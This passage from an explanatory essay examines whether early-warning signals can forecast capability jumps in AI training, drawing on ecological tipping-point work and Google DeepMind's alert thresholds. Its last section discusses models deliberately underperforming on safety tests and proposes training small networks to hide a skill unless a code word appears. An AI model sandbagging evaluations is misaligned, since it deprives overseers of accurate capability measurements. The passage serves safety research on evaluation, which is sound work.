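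A third option is to choose the rule on some of the data and test it on the rest. The yeast researchers had at least 46 wells at each dilution factor, so they could have developed a rule on half of them and measured its errors on the other half. In a lake, the test data should be whole summers, preferably from other lakes, because algae on consecutive days are too similar for a random split of days to test the rule independently. Boettiger and colleagues note that many ecological data sets may not allow this.

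The rule must also include a deadline. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that nobody can test a forecast that a system will tip at some unspecified time. If the forecast is that a bloom will start within 30 days, researchers can count how often it is wrong.

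## Capability jumps that can be produced on demand in small AI models

To test warning signals on AI models as Dai and colleagues tested them on yeast, researchers need a capability jump they can produce repeatedly with little compute. Small neural networks show at least two such jumps.

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into a prediction. Training runs through examples and changes the weights a little at each step to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The weights start at random values set by a number called the random seed. Runs that differ only in their seeds are replicates, like wells of yeast at one dilution factor. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and researchers measure their loss in nats. A loss of x nats on a token means the model gave the correct token a probability of e^(−x).

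### Memorising first and generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on arithmetic tables modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 like hours on a clock. Each network saw part of a table and had to fill in the rest. One network trained on division got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps by memorising them. Its accuracy on the unseen entries hardly rose until about step 100,000 and was close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

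Experimenters can adjust the delay before a model generalises. In a task about combining permutations, when the training data covered 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. Removing five points would therefore multiply the wait by five to eight. Models never generalised on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, even with 95% of the table, so these operations can serve as controls. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also produced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic.

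In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers modulo 113 by converting them to angles and combining the angles, using waves of only five frequencies. The researchers used this finding to define two internal measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only those five frequencies in its output, and excluded loss is its loss on the training data when they remove them.

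| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The networks developed the general method during the middle period of training, before their accuracy on unseen sums improved. Accuracy then rose suddenly when weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised on this task. The pattern held across five random seeds.

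Eight thousand epochs would be a long warning, but nobody could have calculated either measure during the run, because the researchers chose the five frequencies by examining the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the jump will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

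### Continuing repeated patterns

The second jump occurs in language models. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, a model with this ability will predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes this ability to two attention heads, components that move information between tokens. A previous-token head attaches to each token a record of the one before it. An induction head then finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token, and copies that earlier token.

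The researchers measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models of many sizes, the difference was below 0.15 nats after 2.5 billion tokens of training and about 0.4 nats after 5 billion. For the large models, this interval was 1 or 2% of training. Models with a single layer can't chain two attention heads, and they never made the jump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer could combine neighbouring tokens, single-layer models also made the jump, and deeper models made it earlier than before.

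The controls are good, but the internal measure gave little warning because induction heads formed in the same period of training as the ability. For the large models, the researchers had only about 15 snapshots from all of training. They also already knew the mechanism from earlier work.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, got a warning by tracking the first head, the previous-token head, instead of the second. He trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds, and copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head's score passed a set threshold 825 to 1,125 steps earlier (median 975). After calibrating on 15 seeds, Howe forecast the jump to within a 300-step interval for all of the other 15. Across all 30 seeds, the timing of the jump varied by 1,750 steps. The best rule based on training loss ranked the seeds equally well but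 gave a median warning of 50 steps.

For controls, Howe trained ten networks on a language with no repetition and five networks with only one layer. None learned to copy, and none set off the alarm. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token helps even without copying. All ten networks that he had blocked from copying in this language gave false alarms, which shows that an alarm can fail badly when a precursor is useful for something else. Drake and Griffen lacked a comparable control, which would have been water fleas that were hungry but stable. Howe fixed the rule by also requiring a slight improvement in copying itself. The revised rule gave no false alarms in those ten networks and a median warning of 1,900 steps in the ones that did learn to copy.

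The accuracy of the fixed 975-step forecast also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Halving the rate stretched the gap between the alarm and the jump 2.27-fold. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the jump. A proportional rule that Howe fixed in advance worked in all five runs at a new learning rate. The corrected alarms gave no false positives in 33 blocked networks, which is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 9%.

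Other forecasts also rely on knowing the mechanism. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports successful forecasts in all six cases, with a median error of 12.8%, from one attention score taken 0.36% of the way through training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that the wait for induction heads to emerge in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long.

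These are real forecasts, but they don't use critical slowing down. Detecting a previous-token head is more like counting the young bass in Peter Lake than measuring fluctuations in its algae. This works if someone already knows which component the ability depends on.

### Signals that don't need a known mechanism

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tried a more general measure. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape whose position coordinates are the weights. Xu updated the weights using one batch of examples and then another, went back, and repeated the two updates in the opposite order. On an evenly sloping surface the order makes no difference, but on a curved one it does. With θ for the weights, the measure is

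D = |θ(A then B) − θ(B then A)| / (|step A| × |step B|).

The alarm went off when D exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In 12 runs (four arithmetic operations with three seeds each), the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before the model generalised. But D also rose 30- to 50-fold on two operations where the model never generalised. It rose more than 500-fold in the successful runs, but the two groups overlapped early on, when a warning would have been most useful. Xu therefore calls the rise necessary but not sufficient for generalisation.

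A follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), applied the measure to two more tasks: turning commands into sequences of actions and tracking nested brackets. In the command task, 12 of 13 runs generalised, and the alarm preceded the jump in 11 of those 12. In the slowest run, the alarm went off 2.6% of the way to the jump, which Xu counts as a 97% warning window.

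Such an early alarm is little help in predicting when the jump will come. Xu reports that the warning time grows as the waiting time raised to the power 1.18, with a very close fit. For the same 11 runs, an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would give a power of 1.21 and fit almost as closely. The real alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while the jumps came anywhere from step 1,700 to 115,000. The warning time therefore mostly reflects how slowly the network trained, just as the water-flea warning mostly reflected how slowly the researchers cut the food.

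*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) comes closest to using the ecologists' indicators. It analyses oscillations in the training loss with statistics that include "activity", which is the variance, and "mobility", which falls as lag-1 autocorrelation rises. However, it uses oscillations early in training to predict whether a network will generalise at all, and does not test whether variance and autocorrelation rise as the jump approaches.

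Howe also tested forecasts of delayed generalisation in 466 runs. Among the arithmetic runs, some networks had learned the right internal structure but were blocked from generalising, and no forecasting rule could keep false alarms to 5%. A measure that required no knowledge of the correct answers at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It failed on new runs, where it gave false alarms and mostly detected Howe's changes to the training, much as the Peter Lake alarm may have detected fertiliser.

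Studies that use terms from physics often have weaker controls. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) compares the geometry of real training updates with that of artificial random ones. This shows that the real updates have structure, but measuring a false-alarm rate requires networks that train normally and never show a capability jump.

### Does the memorising network lose stability?

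Critical slowing down requires a stable state and something that gradually weakens it. In the yeast experiments, the stable state was the settled population density, and raising the dilution factor weakened it. In a typical grokking run, the data, learning rate and weight decay all stay constant, so no outside change plays that role. Accuracy on unseen examples stays flat for a long time, but the weights keep changing, so flat accuracy does not show that the network has reached a stable state.

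One explanation is a slow drift that never involves a loss of stability. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), the researchers paused training at step 3,000 and multiplied the part of the weights that delays generalisation by a factor c, from 0.03 to 30. The network's predictions on its training data did not change, but generalisation moved by 480 steps for each unit of ln c, exactly as their theory predicted. After k more steps, what remains of that part is proportional to

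c × e^(−k/480).

Doubling it therefore delays the jump by about 330 steps, and multiplying it by ten by about 1,100. It shrinks at a constant rate, and the answers become correct once little enough of it is left. Because the rate of return is constant, there is no critical slowing down to detect, however abruptly accuracy changes.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes instead that the network sits in a real valley until random variation between batches of examples pushes it out. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so doubling the batch size roughly squares the wait. This stable state need not weaken before the network leaves it, so the jump would resemble the chance collapses that Boettiger and Hastings simulated under constant conditions.

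A third possibility is that some part of the network changes slowly enough to act as a driver for the rest. The best candidate is the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, which weight decay reduces over time. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, at one strength of weight decay, networks generalised at a norm of about 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time they took varied sevenfold. This apparent threshold rose to 55 and 63 with weaker weight decay. Howe also tested runs whose norm he had held at levels where untreated networks never generalise, and a forecast based on the norm gave a median warning of zero.

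Delayed generalisation doesn't require a tipping point. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, whose usual loss surface has a single valley and so no second stable state.

Training has one well-studied stability threshold. The loss surface often becomes more sharply curved as training proceeds, until steps of a fixed size overshoot the bottom of the valley. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) models this as a slow passage through a threshold, after which the network can stay near the newly unstable state for a long time. The rate of recovery from disturbances can still be a poor warning of this threshold, because many training methods use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With momentum, disturbances in the paper's model shrink by about 5% a step regardless of the curvature.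 At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the standard equations keep this rate constant until the curvature is about 99.9% of the way to the threshold. The threshold also concerns the size of the training steps, and crossing it need not give the model any new ability.

There is little direct evidence of critical slowing down in training. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) derives it for a simplified model, in which a deviation at one kind of threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√t instead of exponentially, but states that this is not a full theorem about practical networks. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) observed slower settling from around training step 100, but in the grammar of the text that the model generated, not in the weights, so the finding concerns a different system from the one that learns.

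Several researchers have disturbed networks during training, but mostly to see whether or when the jump would still happen. Xu pushed the weights of networks learning modular arithmetic, and all 27 runs generalised at about the usual time. In the bracket task, a single push brought the jump forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes networks that recovered from some temporary training faults but not from others, which suggests that the other faults had moved them into a different basin. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) has a design closer to that of the cyanobacteria experiment, with brief changes in weight decay at successive points along the plateau.

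None of these experiments measured how quickly a network returned to a settled state as a jump approached. The equivalent of the yeast experiment would hold the weight norm at several levels, let the weights settle at each one, disturb them slightly and time their return. The theory would apply if the weights settled and then returned more slowly at levels closer to the jump. If they never settled, there would be no stable state around which to measure variance and autocorrelation.

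### Jumps between model sizes

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This is a different kind of jump, because researchers usually train each size from scratch rather than pushing one model past a threshold. The larger model has no earlier state to leave, so there is no recovery that could slow down before the jump.

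Some of these jumps may also come from the scoring rule. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, consider a task whose answer has L tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For a five-digit sum with one token per digit, this gives:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
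|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

The model makes one fewer mistake per answer in the second row than in the first, but most of its answers still fail a test that accepts only perfect ones. Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits turned the apparent jump into a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. More than 92% of the claimed jumps in a large collection of tests appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

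That is a strong reason to track partial credit, which can reveal progress long before a model passes the test. But pass-fail scoring doesn't explain every jump. The two jumps within training appear in the loss, which has no pass mark. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve, whatever the scoring rule.

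In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could handle longer sums and a group that couldn't. The split remained when they used a continuous loss. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one network per size could see a sudden jump. They found a similar split in a half-billion-parameter language model after resetting its final layers and retraining it 80 times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which used ten seeds at each of five model sizes, reports that abilities also appear sharply and at random during training.

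Variance across seeds could therefore rise before the typical model succeeds. But the changing mix of successes and failures would be enough to raise it, without any slowing of recovery, as happened when turf replaced seaweed. The rise could still be a useful warning. At a size where one network in ten succeeds, a developer who trains a single model has a 10% chance of seeing the ability, while training ten with different seeds gives a 65% chance of seeing it at least once.

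## What a controlled test of AI capability warnings would need

A precursor indicator is performance on an easier task, or a measurement inside a model, that should change before the model gains a more serious ability. An example of an internal measurement is the previous-token head, which forms before a small language model learns to copy. An easier task might be a set of hacking puzzles that a model would master before it could help with a major cyberattack. Neither indicator has to involve critical slowing down, but as with variance in a lake, a test has to measure how often the warning precedes the event and how often it comes when no event follows.

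### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

AI companies already act on such warnings. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The company uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each level, with alert thresholds meant to flag when a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, experts assess the risk and the company plans a response, which usually means protecting the model's weights from theft and limiting misuse.

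The safety buffer is the gap between the alert and the critical level, and it has to cover whatever progress models make between tests. In the first version of its framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. A sixfold interval is much wider than the lead time of Howe's precursor, the only warning whose lead time researchers have measured well. That precursor typically appeared 84% of the way to the jump, so training grew only 1.19-fold between the two. With tests at sixfold intervals, only about one run in ten would have a test in that window. The other runs would show no precursor at one test and the full ability at the next. Training steps in a tiny network are not the same as compute across generations of large models, but nobody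 has published a comparable lead time for large models.

Google DeepMind's record of alarms is hard to evaluate. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but none reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. These alerts could be early warnings or false alarms, and nobody can tell which until a model reaches the critical level.

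Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, then concluded that it had not. The company also revised its framework to focus on the harm a model would add in the real world rather than mainly on capability. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting.

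The revision may well have been an improvement, since answering questions about biology is very different from making a weapon. But if a company redefines an alarm between models, nobody can measure the alarm's error rate. The 2026 framework also lets Google DeepMind move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the model still seems far from the critical level.

The Gemini 3 Pro report says the margin allows for uncertainty in Google DeepMind's threat models and evaluations, but gives no figure for it. The company studied more than ten major cyberattacks and asked experts what each step had cost the attackers. That work helps to decide where the critical level should be, but doesn't show how far below it an alarm has to go off. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

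### Building the test

Researchers could measure lead times and false alarms with abilities nobody fears, such as copying repeated patterns, because small networks gain these on demand.

A controlled test would first need a way to measure the jump in capability without using the warning indicator. Howe counted copying as learned when a network's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats at two checks in a row. He had earlier set the threshold at half of each run's best score, but this failed when one model's score rose sharply late in training and moved the threshold. Xu required three checks in a row because accuracy can swing above and below a threshold at high learning rates.

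The driver could be the share of training text that contains repetition. Howe's networks learned to copy at repetition densities of 0.6 and 0.75 but not at zero, so any threshold lies below 0.6. Researchers could look for a threshold by training groups of networks at several fixed densities, much as the MIT group grew yeast at eight dilution factors. They would then raise the density in small steps in new networks, waiting at each step for the loss to settle.

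In some controls, researchers should raise the density to just below the threshold and hold it there, the equivalent of keeping a water flea population hungry but stable. Other controls should have conditions that encourage the precursor to develop without the ability, as happened in Howe's blocked networks in one of his artificial languages. Howe also separates blocked networks from those that ran out of training time. Networks that ran out of time may have been approaching the jump, so an alarm in one of them isn't clearly false.

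A controlled test would need many seeds. In networks with about 12,000 weights, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that changing the number of processor threads, or moving from a CPU to a GPU, changed whether a network generalised in a sixth of same-seed comparisons. Three simple explanations based on single runs also did not hold when the researchers compared many seeds in pairs. At that rate, if the two runs in each of 60 pairs used different hardware, about ten pairs would end differently even with identical treatment, so the experimenters should fix the hardware as well as the seed.

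Someone other than the analysts should then mix the runs, remove the labels and release the readings one check at a time, because the length of a full record could reveal when the jump occurred. The analysts would commit beforehand to one alarm rule, including how often they check and how late a warning can come and still count.

Howe did much of this. He published his rule with a time stamp, trained new networks and scored them once. The forecast interval contained the jump in all ten networks with a wider design and sparser repetition, and in nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. He built the blocked networks himself, so he presumably knew which they were. That could matter if someone has to decide whether to exclude an odd run, as in the *Didinium* experiment, but it hardly matters for an automatic alarm.

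### What the error rates would mean

Suppose 30 control runs give no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. The experiment therefore rules out only rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 control runs without an alarm, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299. These limits apply only to runs like the controls.

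A false-alarm rate of 10% is a serious problem if jumps are rare. Suppose 5% of runs will jump and a test detects 90% of them. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 will jump, and the test will raise an alarm for 45 of those. It will also raise an alarm for 95 of the 950 runs that won't jump, so only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about a third, will be correct. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only five of the 860 runs without one will jump.

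Published alarms can be much worse than this. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, recorded the probability a network gave to the right answers on 100 training examples. They fitted a simple linear model to how these probabilities changed, and raised an alarm when the linear model's error exceeded ten times its baseline in two consecutive windows. Their indicator is closely related to the one Nathaniel and colleagues applied to cyanobacteria.

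On new seeds, the alarm caught four of the five networks that generalised late, with a median warning of 1,068 steps. It also went off in six of the 12 that did not generalise. The first three rows below show how three of the study's alarm rules performed, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Jumps detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right if 5% of runs jump | Alarms that are right if 30% jump |
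|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 5% | 32% |
| 80% | 50% | 8% | 41% |
| 40% | 25% | 8% | 41% |
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 79% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 97% |

The strictest of the three real rules halves the false alarms of the middle one but also halves the detections, so each alarm is no more likely to be correct. Wang and colleagues also report a high AUC of 0.93, but AUC summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, and a developer has to choose one. Their chosen rule gave almost no alarms on another set of seeds, and they acknowledge that its threshold isn't calibrated.

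They also disturbed the networks during training. A disturbance had about three times as large an effect over the following steps when the indicator was high. This is close to what an ecologist would look for, but a network can respond strongly to a disturbance without recovering slowly.

### Stopping on the alarm, at random and never

To find out whether acting on a warning helps, researchers need a comparison group in which the intervention comes at a time unrelated to each system's own state. The Peter Lake experiment had no lake where fertiliser was stopped on such a date. This is easy to arrange with neural networks. Each network in one group would stop training when its own alarm goes off. Each network in a second group would stop at the step when the alarm went off in a randomly chosen member of the first. A third group would never stop, which would show how many networks would have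 jumped if training had continued. The first two groups would get the same amount of training on average, so a difference between them must come from the timing.

This comparison works only if networks jump at very different times. Howe's 30 matched networks jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If the jumps were spread evenly over that range, with alarms 84% of the way to each, stopping a run at the step of another network's alarm would prevent the jump 93% of the time. A developer could do even better without an alarm by stopping every run at step 5,600. If the jumps were instead spread from step 6,000 to 18,000, using another network's alarm would stop only 65% of runs in time, and a good alarm would have a clear advantage. The experimenters should therefore vary the learning rate, batch size and data between runs without telling the analysts.

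A real developer might remove some training data or add safeguards and then continue training, rather than stop. Researchers can test that too, by copying a network when the alarm goes off and changing the training of only one copy, which is impossible with a lake. They should also briefly fine-tune the stopped networks on the ability in question. If the ability appears after a few more steps, the alarm left too small a margin.

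### A new driver, then a new ability

Passing these tests would show that an alarm works for one driver, one ability and one network size. Researchers should change each of these in turn without refitting the alarm's rule. They should start with the driver, because the warning in yeast was weaker when researchers cut the sugar than when they diluted the yeast. For AI, changing the driver means changing the training data, the size of the network, the fine-tuning or the tools a model can use.

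A rule can fail this test because of the features that made it look good. Howe built a forecaster for delayed generalisation in image recognition that combined several measurements. It gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, with few false alarms. When he changed the training, partly by holding the weight norm at fixed levels, the forecaster stopped giving warnings. His changes had disrupted the measurements that prevented false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic didn't work for images, or vice versa.

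In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect approaching shifts in patchy dryland vegetation. They had similar trouble, with performance often changing dramatically when they swapped the training and test systems.

Changing the training data can also affect some abilities and not others. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes language models that trained briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before moving on to ordinary text. Several abilities tended to appear earlier, but the ability to complete patterns did not. The researchers want a larger sample before drawing firm conclusions. If the result holds, a timing rule calibrated on one ability could be badly wrong for another after the same change in data.

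Evidence from multiple abilities often lacks controls. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked five internal measures in a network with 405,000 weights as it learned arithmetic. One measure, based on the updates that each example would produce, changed before the network learned the skill in all eight difficult cases. Eight out of eight is consistent with a true rate as low as 69%. The count also excludes the natural control, a level of multiplication that the network never learned. If the measure changed there too, it would be a sign of training in general, not of a skill about to appear.

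### Larger models

Public models provide a partial test of the effect of model size. Howe examined seven series of saved models from three families, and in each family the previous-token head formed before copying appeared. In OLMo-2, the head was present without copying after 1 billion tokens of training, and copying was first detected at 21 billion, so the length of the warning is very uncertain. All five series in the Pythia family learned to copy at about 2.1 billion tokens. They shared a batch size and text length, so they can't show whether the head predicts differences between runs.

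Developers would most like to forecast an ability in a large model from small models that lack it. In 2024, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes an ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. They fitted a curve to this shift and used it to estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that the method works only over about a fourfold range of scale, which is less than the sixfold gap between tests in Google DeepMind's original plan.

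Later work has looked for a level of loss at which an ability appears regardless of model size. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found one for a simple recall task. Larger models learned the task from fewer examples, but performance jumped at a loss of around 0.065 in models of every size. In another comparison, the smallest model's performance jumped at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest. A developer could use such a level as an alarm for the next model, but only after measuring it in a smaller model that has already gained the ability. The alarm therefore could not be calibrated for a dangerous ability that no model has yet.

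Small models can also mislead because researchers trained them badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws (formulas for how loss falls as models and data grow) to models with 4 to 34 million weights, then tested the laws on a model with 268 million. The fits were unreliable with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but accurate with 256. Researchers who use one untuned setting in a capability study could therefore mistake poor training for a missing ability. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so a proper search over settings is practical.

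Even with an accurate forecast of a model's loss, researchers may not know which tasks it will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar result, where researchers could predict the average score on a large collection of tasks but not the scores on individual ones. Warnings about dangerous capabilities usually concern something much closer to an individual task than to an average.

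### Costly runs, new tools and hidden abilities

Frontier training runs are few and expensive, so an alarm's error rates would be hard to measure on them. Ten runs without a false alarm would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Tests on small networks can't fill this gap, because nobody knows how error rates change over such a large increase in size, but they can cheaply eliminate bad indicators. If an alarm fails on copying or modular arithmetic, even with full access to the network and hundreds of runs, there is little reason to trust it on frontier models. Passing would justify a trial on somewhat larger models, with the alarm rule unchanged.

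Abilities can also arrive after training, through better prompts, tools or more attempts. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 50 attempts give it a 64% chance of solving it at least once. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with the kind of tools and computing power that later systems built on them will probably have. The protocol can treat tools and attempts like any other driver. Researchers would keep the weights fixed, add tools or attempts in small steps and check whether the alarm comes before the jump, though they couldn't test tools that don't exist yet.

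A model that deliberately does badly on tests is much harder to deal with. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of weapons risks. Researchers could train small networks to hide a harmless skill unless a code word appears, then see which indicators still respond. Indicators based on easier tasks would probably fail if the network hid those skills too, but a measurement of its internals might still work. However, a network trained to hide one skill may be a poor stand-in for a large model that recognises a test without such training. If the large model hides the ability that the warning is meant to predict, researchers also lose their independent measurement of the jump and would record a correct alarm as a false one.
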